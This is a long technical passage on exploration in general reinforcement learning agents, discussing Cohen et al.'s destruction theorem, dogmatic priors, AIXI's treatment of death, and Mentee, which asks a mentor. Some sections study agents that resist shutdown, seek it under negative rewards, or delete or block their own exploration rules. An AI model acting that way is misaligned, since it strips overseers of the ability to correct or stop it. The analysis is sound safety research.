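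Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is the agent from Cohen and colleagues' 2019 paper, and it is strongly asymptotically optimal if it doesn't look further and further ahead over time. It explores by means of expeditions, which are plans to act for m steps in whatever way promises the most information. An expedition may have begun at the current step or at any of the m − 1 steps before it. For each of these m possibilities, Inq takes the expedition's next action with probability

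min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain},

where η is a constant. The caps for expeditions of length m add up to 1/(m(m + 1)), and the total over all lengths is 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1, so the probabilities never exceed 1.

Inq draws again at each step, so it doesn't commit itself to finishing an expedition. For a three-step expedition the cap is 1/36, so these draws alone take it through all three steps with a probability of at most 1 in 46,656. An agent that had to finish every long expedition would be far from optimal each time it was in the middle of one. Thompson sampling fails the strong definition for this reason. Leike and colleagues give an example in which the agent can earn 1/2 at every step by staying where it is. It can also leave and take two steps without reward in another direction, which might lead to a higher reward from some unknown time onwards. The agent tests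 this infinitely often. Halfway through each test, turning back would mean one more step without reward, but the agent goes on, which means at least two. Its value is then below the best by at least (γ − γ²)/2, where γ is the factor by which the weights fall at each step, or 0.045 if γ = 0.9. This shortfall recurs in every test, so it doesn't converge to zero.

The 2019 paper also compares simplified versions of the three agents on square grids, where one cell gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Over 50 runs, Inq did about as well as BayesExp, and it did better than Thompson sampling on the larger 20 × 20 grid. These grids had no traps, so the test measured how quickly the agents found the reward, but not how much exploring might harm them.

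### Why an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything

A researcher who helped prove the theorem on destruction wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing a great deal. An asymptotically optimal agent can't leave such a question unsettled.

The theorem concerns events, meaning anything that may happen in the agent's endless history. An event is accessible infinitely often if some situation keeps recurring from which a plan of a fixed length would cause the event with at least a fixed probability ε. A program must be able to recognise the situation and compute the plan. If no such situation and plan exist, the event becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues assume that, in the real environment, the agent's value does not come arbitrarily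 close to 1, the maximum, as time goes on. They call this assumption No Heaven. Under it, they prove that for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1.

To see why, suppose that an agent finds itself next to a red button infinitely often but presses it only three times. Imagine another environment that is identical to the real one until the fourth press and gives a reward of 1 at every step after that. The agent never presses the button a fourth time, so its observations have the same probabilities in both environments and it behaves the same way in both. In the imagined environment, whenever the agent is next to the button after its third press, pressing again would bring a value of 1. But under the No Heaven assumption, the value of the agent's actual behavior stays below 1 by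 some margin. The shortfall B(t) − V(t) therefore exceeds this margin infinitely often, and the agent isn't strongly optimal in the imagined environment.

A program that can compute the real environment and count to four can also compute the imagined one, so the imagined environment belongs to the class in which the agent has to be optimal. This is a contradiction, and the same argument works for any number of presses, so the agent must press the button infinitely often. This holds however much evidence the agent has gathered against the button, because the imagined environment is consistent with all of it. It also holds however improbable the agent finds that environment, because the definition requires optimality in every environment of the class.

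Cohen and colleagues generalise this in their Try Everything Lemma. For any computable plan, any number of steps m and any recognisable situation that occurs infinitely often, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow the plan for m steps in a row from that situation infinitely often. The proof uses induction on m to rule out an agent that keeps starting a plan of several steps but stops before the end. Suppose that the agent completes the first m − 1 steps infinitely often but all m steps only three times. In the environment that gives maximum reward forever after the fourth complete run, the agent is one action away from that reward infinitely often after its third complete run, but never takes the action. Like the agent that ignored the button, it is therefore not strongly asymptotically optimal.

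If destruction remains accessible, the agent infinitely often follows the plan that leads to it. It survives each complete attempt with probability at most 1 − ε, so its chance of surviving N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N, which goes to zero as N grows. For example, if crossing a narrow ledge carries a 10% risk of a fatal fall, the agent has about a 0.5% chance of surviving 50 crossings. For a working shutdown command, ε is close to 1, so the agent will usually shut itself down on the first attempt.

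The No Heaven assumption excludes the case in which the agent already gets nearly the maximum reward forever and has nothing to gain from the button. The agent can still get a reward of 1 infinitely often, as long as these rewards don't fill nearly all of the future it cares about. According to Cohen and colleagues, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even if a heaven is within reach. Leike and colleagues had already remarked in 2016 that such an agent has to try every trap, since there could be "hidden treasure" inside.

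### Destroyed or incapacitated

The theorem's conclusion also holds if an agent loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, reasoning that a capable agent in the real world has many ways to destroy itself and would have to lose much of its power to act before none remained. They mention that mental hospitals are wary even of pens. A robot that has fallen into a smooth-walled shaft and can't reach its own off switch is incapacitated in this sense. The label doesn't suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself.

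But destruction can also become inaccessible in harmless ways. If an engineer disconnects the shutdown command and puts a railing along the ledge, the agent may satisfy the theorem without being harmed. The definition also requires a fixed ε, so an event counts as inaccessible if the risk of each attempt falls towards zero. For example, if successive attempts carry risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the agent has a 1/2 chance of surviving infinitely many of them, by the same calculation as for the 1/n² schedule. The result is therefore less grim if the environment becomes safer while the agent explores.

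Cohen and colleagues accept that, under some definitions, destruction could become inaccessible for reasons unrelated to incapacity, and they deliberately don't choose a definition. Destruction could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. But an agent might meet either condition after arranging for a copy of itself to run on another machine, and on some views of personal identity it would then have survived.

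The version for weakly optimal agents covers only dangers that come up regularly, meaning on a share of steps that stays above some positive level. If the agent passes the ledge once every hundred steps, it will try the crossing infinitely often. If it passes the ledge only on steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and never looks more than a fixed distance ahead, it can turn away every time, because the resulting shortfalls disappear from the long-run average. Neither version covers Thompson sampling unless someone proves it weakly optimal, but its repeated random draws still lead it to the shutdown command.

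### Two doors

An agent can be asymptotically optimal despite its past mistakes, but those mistakes still count toward its regret, which is the gap between its total reward and what it would have earned if it had known the environment from the start. In environments with traps, no agent can guarantee low regret. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, a choice between two actions.

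Suppose an agent must choose between two irreversible actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever and the other to a reward of 0, and nothing indicates which is which. If the agent chooses the first action with probability p, its expected regret over T steps is (1 − p)T when the first action is the good one and pT when the second is. These add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. A more intelligent agent can't guarantee less than T/2 either, because it gets no information until it has acted, and by then it can't change its choice.

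Waiting doesn't help either. Suppose the agent can stay outside for a reward of 1/2 per step. If it stays forever, its regret is T/2 whichever door is the good one. It also fails to be asymptotically optimal, because its value remains 1/2 while the best attainable value is 1. To satisfy even the weak definition, it must eventually go through a door without knowing where it leads, and once inside it satisfies the definition even if it chose the wrong door.

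### What it buys to assume that mistakes are recoverable

If the agent could come back through either door, a wrong choice would lose it only the time the return took. The ergodicity assumption guarantees that the agent can come back. In a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action, this assumption makes possible algorithms whose regret after T steps grows like √T, so the average loss per step goes to zero.

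The regret from exploring depends on how long the agent takes to get back to where it was. Leike and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to √(DSAT), where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, T is the number of time steps and D is the diameter, the average travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect. If the return trip takes 100 times as long, this bound is 10 times as high. If the agent cannot return, D is infinite and the regret guarantee disappears. Cohen and colleagues note that an algorithm that relies on ergodicity can fail catastrophically when that assumption is false, whereas algorithms that assume a particular distribution of noise often do only slightly worse when the real noise is different.

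Leike and colleagues use a different assumption, recoverability. Suppose that an agent follows the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to the optimal one. Its prospects may be worse than if it had acted optimally all along. In a recoverable environment, this difference goes to zero as t increases:

sup |E[B(t) after acting optimally] − E[B(t) after following π]| → 0,

where the supremum is taken over all policies π. The agent doesn't have to be able to return to its starting point. If it has struck its only match but can earn just as much without one, it has done something irreversible, yet the environment may still be recoverable.

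Under this assumption, regret grows more slowly than T for any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean, including Thompson sampling. The theorem also requires that the weights γ(t) stay positive and never increase, and that the number of steps the agent looks ahead grows more slowly than t. If the lookahead grew faster, the agent might keep spending a fixed share of its time on exploration. Leike and colleagues can't say how fast the average regret shrinks, because they assume so little else about the environment.

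How far the agent looks ahead also affects which environments count as recoverable. Suppose that recovering from a mistake always takes 10 steps without reward. If the agent cares equally about the next 20 steps and ignores the rest, it loses half of the reward it could otherwise expect, whatever its age. If it looks 1,000 steps ahead, it loses 1%. The loss can shrink to zero only if the agent looks further ahead as it ages. If the weights on future rewards fall by a constant factor each step, as is common, the agent always looks equally far ahead, and the environment is then recoverable only if recovery keeps getting faster. Leike and colleagues suggest weighting the reward at step t by e^(−√t)/√t, which makes the agent look ahead by a number of steps that grows like √t.

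In an environment without recovery, even an agent that knows all the rules can have a regret proportional to T, because it discounts the future. Suppose the first step has a weight of 0.5 and each later step has half the weight of the one before. The agent can have either a single reward of 1 followed by nothing, or 0.4 at every step. The first option has a value of 0.5 and the second a value of 0.4, so the agent takes the single reward and earns 1 over 1,000 steps instead of 400.

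When mistakes are recoverable, the agent can keep experimenting indefinitely. For any countable list of recoverable environments, *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) constructs a policy that tries each environment as a hypothesis infinitely often. Each time, it works towards the best long-run average reward possible in that environment, until it comes close or the evidence against that environment becomes too strong. Some classes of environments need no special exploration. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that if a single policy reaches the best average reward in every environment of a class, so does the policy that maximises expected reward under a weighted mixture of those environments. The theorem doesn't apply to the two doors, because no single policy succeeds in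 both environments.

When an agent can't recover from some mistakes, it needs information from elsewhere. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (2019), Maillard and colleagues let the learner specify a policy and request a roll-out, which is a record of what happens when something else carries out the policy. In a large class of environments with irreversible transitions, their algorithm achieves what they call active regret of order √T with only about log T steps of requested roll-outs. Over a million steps, ignoring constant factors, that means a regret of 1,000 with 14 requested steps. One roll-out through the left-hand door would settle the two-door problem, provided the learner doesn't suffer the consequences if that door is the bad one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends low-regret guarantees to environments with infinitely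 many states, using a mentor in place of roll-outs, but it doesn't remove the obstacle for an agent that has to explore alone.

### How far the theorem on destruction reaches

No computer program can fully satisfy the theorem's premise. Lattimore and Hutter show that for any deterministic program there is an environment that runs a copy of it to predict its next action, then gives a reward of 1 for any other action. The program earns nothing, although it could have earned 1 at every step. Cohen and colleagues (2019) note that, by a similar argument, programs that use randomness cannot be strongly optimal. A real machine can therefore only approximate Inq, for example by considering a smaller class of environments.

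The proof may fail for a smaller class of environments, because it needs the class to include an environment in which one more trial opens heaven. If the agent knows for certain that its shutdown command never leads to any reward, it can be asymptotically optimal without trying the command. But a small class does not protect the agent without such knowledge, since the two-door problem has only two environments and still forces an asymptotically optimal agent to gamble.

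The theorem also assumes an infinite lifetime and sets no limit on how long the agent may survive. Suppose a Thompson sampling agent halves an environment's probability for every extra bit in its shortest description, and draws one environment per second. If the environment where shutdown leads to heaven has a 10-bit description, the agent will draw it after about 17 minutes on average. With a 50-bit description, this takes about 36 million years. An agent that runs for only ten years might never try the fatal action, but the guarantee of optimality has no deadline, so it doesn't ensure good performance within those ten years either.

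Cohen and colleagues present their results as applying to any agent that can't rule out any computable environment. This is broader than what they prove, because an agent can consider every computable environment possible without being asymptotically optimal in all of them. One example, which they discuss, is AIXI. It maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments, but it is not asymptotically optimal and may at some point decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

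## What if the agent explores only when it expects to gain from it?

AIXI has no exploration rule because, like any Bayes-optimal agent, it already counts what it could learn from an action as part of the action's value. It compares plans for its whole future and follows the one with the highest expected utility under its prior. A plan can include steps such as "pull the right lever once, and keep pulling it if the reward is high", so the best plan can include an action that looks worse in the short term. The value of information is the increase in expected utility from being able to base later choices on what the agent finds out.

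Suppose that the left lever pays 5 every day. The right lever either pays 10 every day, with a probability of 20%, or never pays anything. The agent has N days left. If it never tries the right lever, it earns 5N. If it tries the lever on the first day and then keeps to the better one, it expects

0.2 × 10N + 0.8 × 5(N − 1) = 6N − 4,

which is more than 5N if N is greater than 4. With three days left the agent doesn't bother, but with 100 days left it expects 596 instead of 500.

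Now suppose that a right lever that pays nothing also jams both levers for good. Trying it earns 2N on average, which is less than 5N however many days remain. The agent could do nothing useful after learning that the lever is bad, so the trial is just a gamble, and the agent would take it only if the chance of a good lever were above one half.

A Bayes-optimal agent applies the same reasoning to its shutdown command. A Thompson sampling agent eventually acts on a 0.1% belief that shutdown leads to the maximum reward forever. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same belief values the command at 0.001, assuming that shutdown otherwise brings no reward. It won't shut itself down as long as it expects more than that from staying on, however many times it makes the comparison. *Musings on Exploration* says the true reason to explore is that the agent believes the action won't lead into a trap and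 the knowledge will make up for the temporary loss within its time horizon.

### When another trial stops paying

Cohen and colleagues give an example in which such an agent explores early on but may later stop exploring for good. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i (1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1, 1/24 for step 2 and so on). The weight of future rewards is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1.

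If the agent never tries action 1, its value is 0.5. If it tries the action at step 0, it has a 1/4 chance of getting 1 forever. Otherwise it gets nothing at step 0 and 1/2 at every later step, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

so an agent that never explores is not Bayes-optimal here.

Suppose instead that the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The later starting steps had a total prior probability of 1/204, compared with 1/2 for "never", so the agent now gives "never" a probability of 102/103. Even if action 1 were to bring 1 forever from the next trial in all the remaining cases, that trial would be worth at most

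102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455.

This is below 0.5, so the agent returns to action 0. Taking action 0 teaches it nothing about action 1, so its probabilities stay the same and it never tries action 1 again. If action 1 starts to give a reward of 1 at step 1,000, the agent will still get 1/2 forever. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal, even though its calculations are correct.

How soon the agent gives up depends on its patience. By the same bound, with a discount factor of γ, a failure at step k rules out another trial if k + 2 is greater than 1/(1 − γ). This condition holds from step 9 for a discount factor of 0.9, from step 99 for 0.99, and from step 999 for 0.999. Giving up doesn't make the agent safer, because this example has no trap and the agent loses only half a unit of reward in a failed trial.

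### Settling on the wrong price

Economists have studied the same problem for a seller who doesn't know how many customers will buy at each price. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated the possible prices as the levers of a bandit problem. He showed that a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices and follows the optimal policy may never learn the true demand, and may settle permanently on the wrong price.

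Suppose a shop gets one customer a day, and every customer buys at a price of 5. At a price of 10, either 60% of customers buy, for an average of 6 a day, or only 10% do, for an average of 1. The seller thinks the stronger demand is 80% likely, so the expected daily revenue at the high price is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5, the same as at the low price. The seller starts with the high price because it loses no revenue on average and provides information about demand.

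If the first three customers refuse, the probability of strong demand falls to 26%. With a discount factor of 0.9, another attempt is then worth at most

0.26 × 6 + 0.74 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5) ≈ 4.96,

even if one more day at the high price were to reveal the demand completely. The seller therefore switches to the low price. Every customer buys at that price whatever the demand at 10, so the seller learns nothing more and has no reason to go back. If demand is in fact strong, three refusals in a row have a probability of 0.4³, or 6.4%. At least that share of sellers who calculate perfectly will charge the wrong price forever.

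The seller may learn even less if the buyer understands that the seller is learning from their choices. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* finds that a seller facing such a buyer often does best by posting prices that reveal no useful information.

The seller in the example gets stuck because sales at 5 provide no evidence about demand at 10. *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy* (Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis) studies the case where the average reward of every lever is a linear function of a single unknown number. The agent can then learn about all the levers from pulling one. The paper shows that, with discounted rewards and no final day, the optimal policy eventually settles on the best lever, and so does a greedy policy that never explores on purpose.

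Discounting also contributes to the problem, because it limits how much a later gain can be worth. But an agent that doesn't discount may have no best plan. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an action that gives a reward only the first time the agent takes it. The reward is 1 − 1/t at step t, and nothing else gives any reward. The agent can always get more by waiting one more step, but if it waits forever it gets nothing.

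### A prior that forbids every deviation

The seller at least tried the high price before giving up on it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a Bayes-optimal agent may never deviate from a fixed policy at all, because it considers the risk of ruin too great. This possibility is the main objection to relying on the value of information.

AIXI gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and the length of a program depends on the programming language, or in theory on the choice of universal Turing machine. For pure prediction of a deterministic sequence this choice makes little difference, because a different machine adds at most a constant to the bound on the number of errors. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no such protection. Their proof takes any computable policy π, such as "do nothing", and constructs a prior that makes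 the agent stick to it:

- let ξ be the average of all computable environments under some ordinary prior;
- let ν be an environment that behaves like ξ while the agent follows π and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation;
- replace ξ with ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, where ε is a small positive number.

The two weights don't have to add up to 1 in this framework. ν and ξ make the same predictions as long as the agent follows π, so no observation can change their relative weights, and the agent always gives ν a probability of 1/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.01, this is about 99%, and a deviation is worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, even if it would earn the maximum reward in every case where ν is false. The agent therefore follows π whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior because it can make the agent conform to any "dogmatic ideology".

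The agent still gives every computable environment a positive probability, but it never makes the one observation that could correct its belief that exploring leads to ruin. *Musings on Exploration* compares this to a logical-inductor agent that keeps taking a bad action because of a wealthy trader.

If an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, even though random guessing would get half of them right. In a bandit problem, such a prior can keep the agent on any lever with a nonzero average payoff. In the prediction task, the agent avoids this problem if it cares only about the next reward, because the prospect of later ruin then doesn't deter it.

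A dogmatic prior can also favour an irreversible action. Leike and Hutter prove that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy has some universal prior under which it is the only optimal policy, including the policy of shutting down on the first step. Weighing the value of information protects an agent from irreversible actions only if its prior assigns reasonable probabilities to their consequences.

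The theorem shows that such priors exist, but not that a designer is likely to choose one. Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural, but have no satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One idea is to require that the chosen machine and a standard one can each simulate the other with a short program. But a dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 needs only 7 extra bits to simulate the standard one. In the other direction, the bound on the program's length depends on the complexity of the standard machine, π and ε, so a simple dogma such as "do nothing" adds little to it. The requirement also doesn't specify which machine should be the standard. The problem can arise even if the average ξ is not among the possible environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adapts the proof by pairing each environment with a version of itself that punishes any deviation.

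Bayesian agents are generally vulnerable to dogmatic priors, but Leike and Hutter note that in ergodic Markov decision processes, where the agent can recover from any mistake, a Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if it looks further and further ahead over time. In other environments, adding an exploration rule can overcome the prior's bias, but they point out that this requires BayesExp to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be "extremely costly or dangerous".

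### Traps that leave evidence elsewhere

*Musings on Exploration* accepts the theorem but expects such false fears to be rare in practice, because clues about a trap usually turn up elsewhere. For example, if the laws of physics allowed a very powerful particle accelerator to collapse the vacuum, experiments at lower energies should be able to detect signs of this.

The essay also argues that a false trap without such clues would be improbable from the start. It would require an extra physical law that applies only when the agent takes one particular action, and under AIXI's prior each bit needed to describe this law halves its probability. If the law takes 20 bits, its probability is about one in a million. An agent that now earns 0.5 per step and expects 0.6 from the new action if the law doesn't hold would still try it.

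This argument depends on the language in which the agent describes the world. The dogmatic prior corresponds to a language in which the extra law adds almost no complexity. The essay's reply is therefore a reason to expect few false traps under an ordinary prior, but it doesn't show that a given prior is ordinary. While the agent still knows too little to find indirect evidence, the essay's solution is for the agent to ask a human.

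The commenter who gave the example of heaven and hell thought the essay underestimated the problem. Any broad prior includes simple hypotheses that predict well for a long time and then, at a critical moment, switch to predictions meant to manipulate the agent. The agent then faces an irreversible decision with no earlier evidence to help it.

The heaven-and-hell example also shows that an agent's regret depends on how one divides its prior into hypotheses. If action A's 70% chance of heaven and action B's 50% are pure chance, and heaven gives a reward of 1 per step, choosing A brings an expected reward of 0.7T over T steps. The agent's regret is then zero, because even an agent that knew these chances could not do better.

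We can also divide the same prior into worlds in which both outcomes are already fixed. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 15% chance that A leads to hell and B to heaven. Choosing A still brings 0.7T on average, but its expected regret is now 0.15T, because the agent is compared with someone who knows which world it is in. The regret has changed even though the agent's beliefs, choice and expected reward are the same.

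Physics might present the same ambiguity. A particular gamble may be the best available policy if quantum events are truly random, but an agent that knew a deeper theory that could predict them might regard it as suicidal. The commenter concluded that nobody can realistically promise an agent that almost certainly copes with every trap. A designer can reasonably aim for an agent that acts optimally according to the designer's own present beliefs. This goal doesn't require low regret in every world, which is impossible, but the agent can still fall into a trap that its designer thought unlikely.

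### Would the agent remove its own exploration rule?

If an agent can rewrite its own program, it might delete a rule that makes it explore. *Musings on Exploration* predicts that this will happen as the agent matures, because the rule occasionally overrides the agent's judgment and may cause a catastrophe. For AIXI, the essay notes that adding exploration to the agent's ordinary policy lowers its expected utility, as calculated with AIXI's own probabilities.

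By definition, a Bayes-optimal policy already includes every experiment the agent considers worthwhile, so by the agent's own estimate, an extra exploration rule can only add experiments that aren't worthwhile. In the example from Cohen and colleagues, after the failure at step 100, the agent values another trial at no more than 0.455 and would delete a rule that forced it to make one. It would do this even in a world where action 1 starts to give reward at step 1,000. An agent with a dogmatic prior would likewise expect ruin from the rule that could correct its beliefs. If deleting the rule also deviates from the dogma, the agent might leave it in place and try to block its effects.

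Another commenter under the essay was not convinced, arguing that an agent that recognises that its exploration steps are useful has a reason to keep them. The commenter compared them to the chicken rule, by which an agent takes any action that it can prove it won't take. Without this rule, it is unclear how an agent that reasons by proof could make decisions at all, and the agent could see that deleting the rule would destroy its ability to reason about alternatives. What the agent would do if it found such a proof affects how well it can reason when it finds none, so it would be a mistake to judge the rule only by what the agent loses by obeying it.

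The two sides have different agents in mind. AIXI's prior gives it expectations for every action, tried or untried, so it can evaluate a policy without exploring. A logical-inductor agent may have sensible estimates for untried actions only because it explores. If it stopped exploring, the estimates it had used to evaluate stopping could become unreliable. The commenter thought that an agent might need the chicken rule as a foundation but learn to set it aside where it does harm, and suggested that the same might apply to exploration. But the comparison may not hold, because much of the theory of the chicken rule depends on Löb's theorem, which the commenter also pointed out fails when "provable" is replaced with "at least 95% probable".

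A rule that requires the agent to try every available action also requires it to try deleting the rule, if it can. If that action stays available and the agent keeps exploring at a constant rate, it will eventually delete the rule, whether or not it thinks this is a good idea.

Even if one accepts the Bayesian argument, there is a practical reason to keep some exploration rule. The commenter who discussed heaven and hell pointed out that a Bayes-optimal policy is harder to compute. If an agent has a finite set of hypotheses, each a finite Markov decision process, it can run a version of Thompson sampling in polynomial time. The commenter believed, but was not fully certain, that no polynomial-time method exists for the Bayes-optimal policy.

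### What shutdown is worth to the agent

A Bayes-optimal agent will shut itself down if it expects shutdown to be better than staying on, but not out of curiosity. To make that comparison, it must assign a value to a future in which it observes nothing.

AIXI gets this value from a technical feature of its prior. The prior covers all computable environments, and some of the programs that describe them stop producing output at some point. No algorithm can sort these programs out in advance, so the probabilities of all possible next observations may add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability,

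L = 1 − Σ P(e | history, a),

as the probability that the agent dies if it takes action a, where the sum runs over every possible next observation and reward e. Death here means that the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. This describes a real shutdown better than an endless series of zero rewards does. But the two are equivalent for the agent's choices: Martin and colleagues prove that every policy has the same value as it would if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. No designer has to write this zero into the agent.

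Because death is worth 0, whether the agent seeks or avoids it depends on the range of the other rewards. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids actions certain to kill it immediately if rewards are never negative and some other action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, it seeks death whenever an action is certain to cause it. For example, an agent that expects a reward of 0.6 per step will stay on. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the agent expects −0.4 per step, so it prefers to shut down and get 0.

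In standard reinforcement learning, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, because it raises the value of every policy equally. Here the agent receives the constant only while it is alive, so it can affect which policy is best. If the designer instead models death as an explicit state and subtracts 1 from that state's reward as well, death is worth −1 and the agent does not shut itself down.

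The constant can change the agent's choice even when all rewards remain positive. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment where action 1 gives a reward of 1 safely. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a chance of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. With a weight of 2^(−t) on step t, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth

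2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

so the agent plays safe. If the designer subtracts 0.9 from both rewards, they become 0.1 and 1.1. The safe policy is now worth 0.1 and the risky one about 0.37, so the agent prefers an even chance of death at every step.

Martin and colleagues relate this to the shutdown problem, which is that an intelligent agent may resist being switched off in order to preserve itself. They suggest a designer could use negative rewards as a tripwire. An agent that wanted to end its own existence would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself until it threatened people. They add that such an agent would itself be dangerous and would need a relatively safe way to destroy itself, which is hard to provide.

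### Survival as evidence of safety

An agent that doesn't know its environment must also estimate how likely each action is to kill it. It can learn this only from actions it survives, because it makes no observations after a fatal one.

Suppose an agent has to cross a ledge repeatedly, and thinks it equally likely that the ledge is safe or that each crossing has a 10% chance of killing it. Each crossing it survives multiplies the odds that the ledge is dangerous by 0.9. After 10 crossings, the agent thinks the probability that the ledge is dangerous is about 26%, and after 50, about 0.5%. It then puts the risk of the next crossing at about 0.05%, but if the ledge is dangerous, the risk is still 10%.

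Martin and colleagues prove that this happens in general. For any risky environment, there is a safe version that gives the same relative probabilities to all observations but never kills the agent. As the agent survives, its belief in the risky environment can only fall relative to its belief in the safe one. If the agent uses AIXI's prior and the real environment is computable, its estimate of the probability of death along the path it follows goes to zero, whatever the real probability is. They attribute this to an observation selection effect, since the agent can look back only on histories in which it survived.

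The agent is reasoning sensibly. Of 1,000 agents on dangerous ledges, about 5 would survive 50 crossings, while all 1,000 on safe ledges would. So if the prior was right, an agent that has survived is very likely to be on a safe ledge. But the few survivors on dangerous ledges are very overconfident, and their next crossing is as risky as their first.

The agent can still be cautious about actions it has never tried. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can either stay where it is, which is always safe, or jump off a cliff, which is always fatal. If it never jumps, its survival is no evidence that jumping is safe, because it would have survived whether or not jumping was fatal. It becomes sure that it will live forever, but it may still believe that a jump would kill it. Similarly, if it has never used a shutdown command, its estimate of what the command does stays at its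 prior unless it finds evidence elsewhere.

### Death or ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability means death. A program in the prior may stop producing output because it is a poor predictor, and they know of no strong argument that this tends to coincide with a real chance of death. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of distributing the missing probability over possible continuations. It values a policy by its lowest expected utility across the set, which can be calculated with the Choquet integral.

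If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, so the agent assigns the same values as under the death interpretation. The two interpretations give different values in the perilous environment, where the lowest possible reward is 1. An ignorant agent assumes that it will still get at least 1 per step when the predictions run out. This adds 2/3 to the value of the risky policy, raising it to 4/3, so the agent prefers it to the safe policy, which has a value of 1. If the missing probability means death, this is the wrong choice.

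However, adding a constant to all rewards no longer reverses the agent's preferences, because the worst case moves by the same amount. With rewards between −1 and 0, the worst continuation is −1 forever, so the agent has no special reason to seek out missing probability.

Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that ignorance by itself justifies assuming the worst. The agent could instead ignore the programs that have stopped making predictions and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In the perilous environment, an agent that does this expects a reward of 2 at every step and gives the risky policy a value of 2.

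Rescaling would be especially misleading for a shutdown command. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step and is 99% sure that the command will end all its observations. In the remaining 1% of cases, the command fails and the agent gets a reward of 1 at every later step. If the agent treats missing probability as death, it values the command at 0.01 and stays on. If it rescales, it considers only the cases where the command fails, so it values the command at 1 and shuts itself down.

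## Can a trusted mentor do the exploring instead?

A Bayes-optimal agent must judge an untried action by its prior, which may be badly wrong about the consequences. A mentor is a trusted person or program that the agent can let choose an action. It can supply some of the missing information by taking actions that the agent would not have taken, while the agent observes the results. Cohen and colleagues prove that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, and then propose an agent called Mentee that explores only through a mentor. At every step, Mentee either takes the action it currently rates highest or lets the mentor choose.

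The designer must be able to trust the mentor not to cause the disasters that make exploration dangerous, but the mentor doesn't have to be good at the task. It could be a pilot for flying, a surgeon for surgery, or an existing program that is safe but performs poorly. Mentee could learn to outperform such a program.

### How Mentee decides when to ask

Mentee starts with a prior over all computable environments and another over the policies that the mentor might be following. At each step, it does the following:

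- estimate how much it would learn if the mentor chose the next m actions, for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on;
- convert these estimates into a probability β, and let the mentor choose the action with that probability;
- otherwise take the action that maximises expected discounted reward under its current beliefs;
- update its beliefs about the environment, and also its beliefs about the mentor if the mentor chose the action.

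Mentee measures information gain as BayesExp does, but also counts changes in its beliefs about the mentor. Mentee predicts the mentor's actions by averaging over the policies it still considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. The probability of handing over the choice at step t is

β(t) = Σ Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{1, (η/m) × G(m, t − k)},

where G(m, s) is the information that Mentee expected at step s to gain from m steps of mentoring, and η is a constant. The sums run over all m and over k from 0 to m − 1, but no further back than the agent's first step. If η is 0.1 and Mentee expects to learn 2 bits from the mentor's next action, the term for m = 1 contributes 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.1.

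This is close to Inq's formula, except that Mentee counts only what it could learn from the mentor's behaviour, while Inq counts what it could learn from the most informative plan it can find. An experiment that Mentee is sure the mentor would never carry out adds nothing to β, however informative it would be.

### Why it needs the mentor less and less

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, β goes to zero and Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's:

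lim inf [V(Mentee) − V(mentor)] ≥ 0 as t → ∞.

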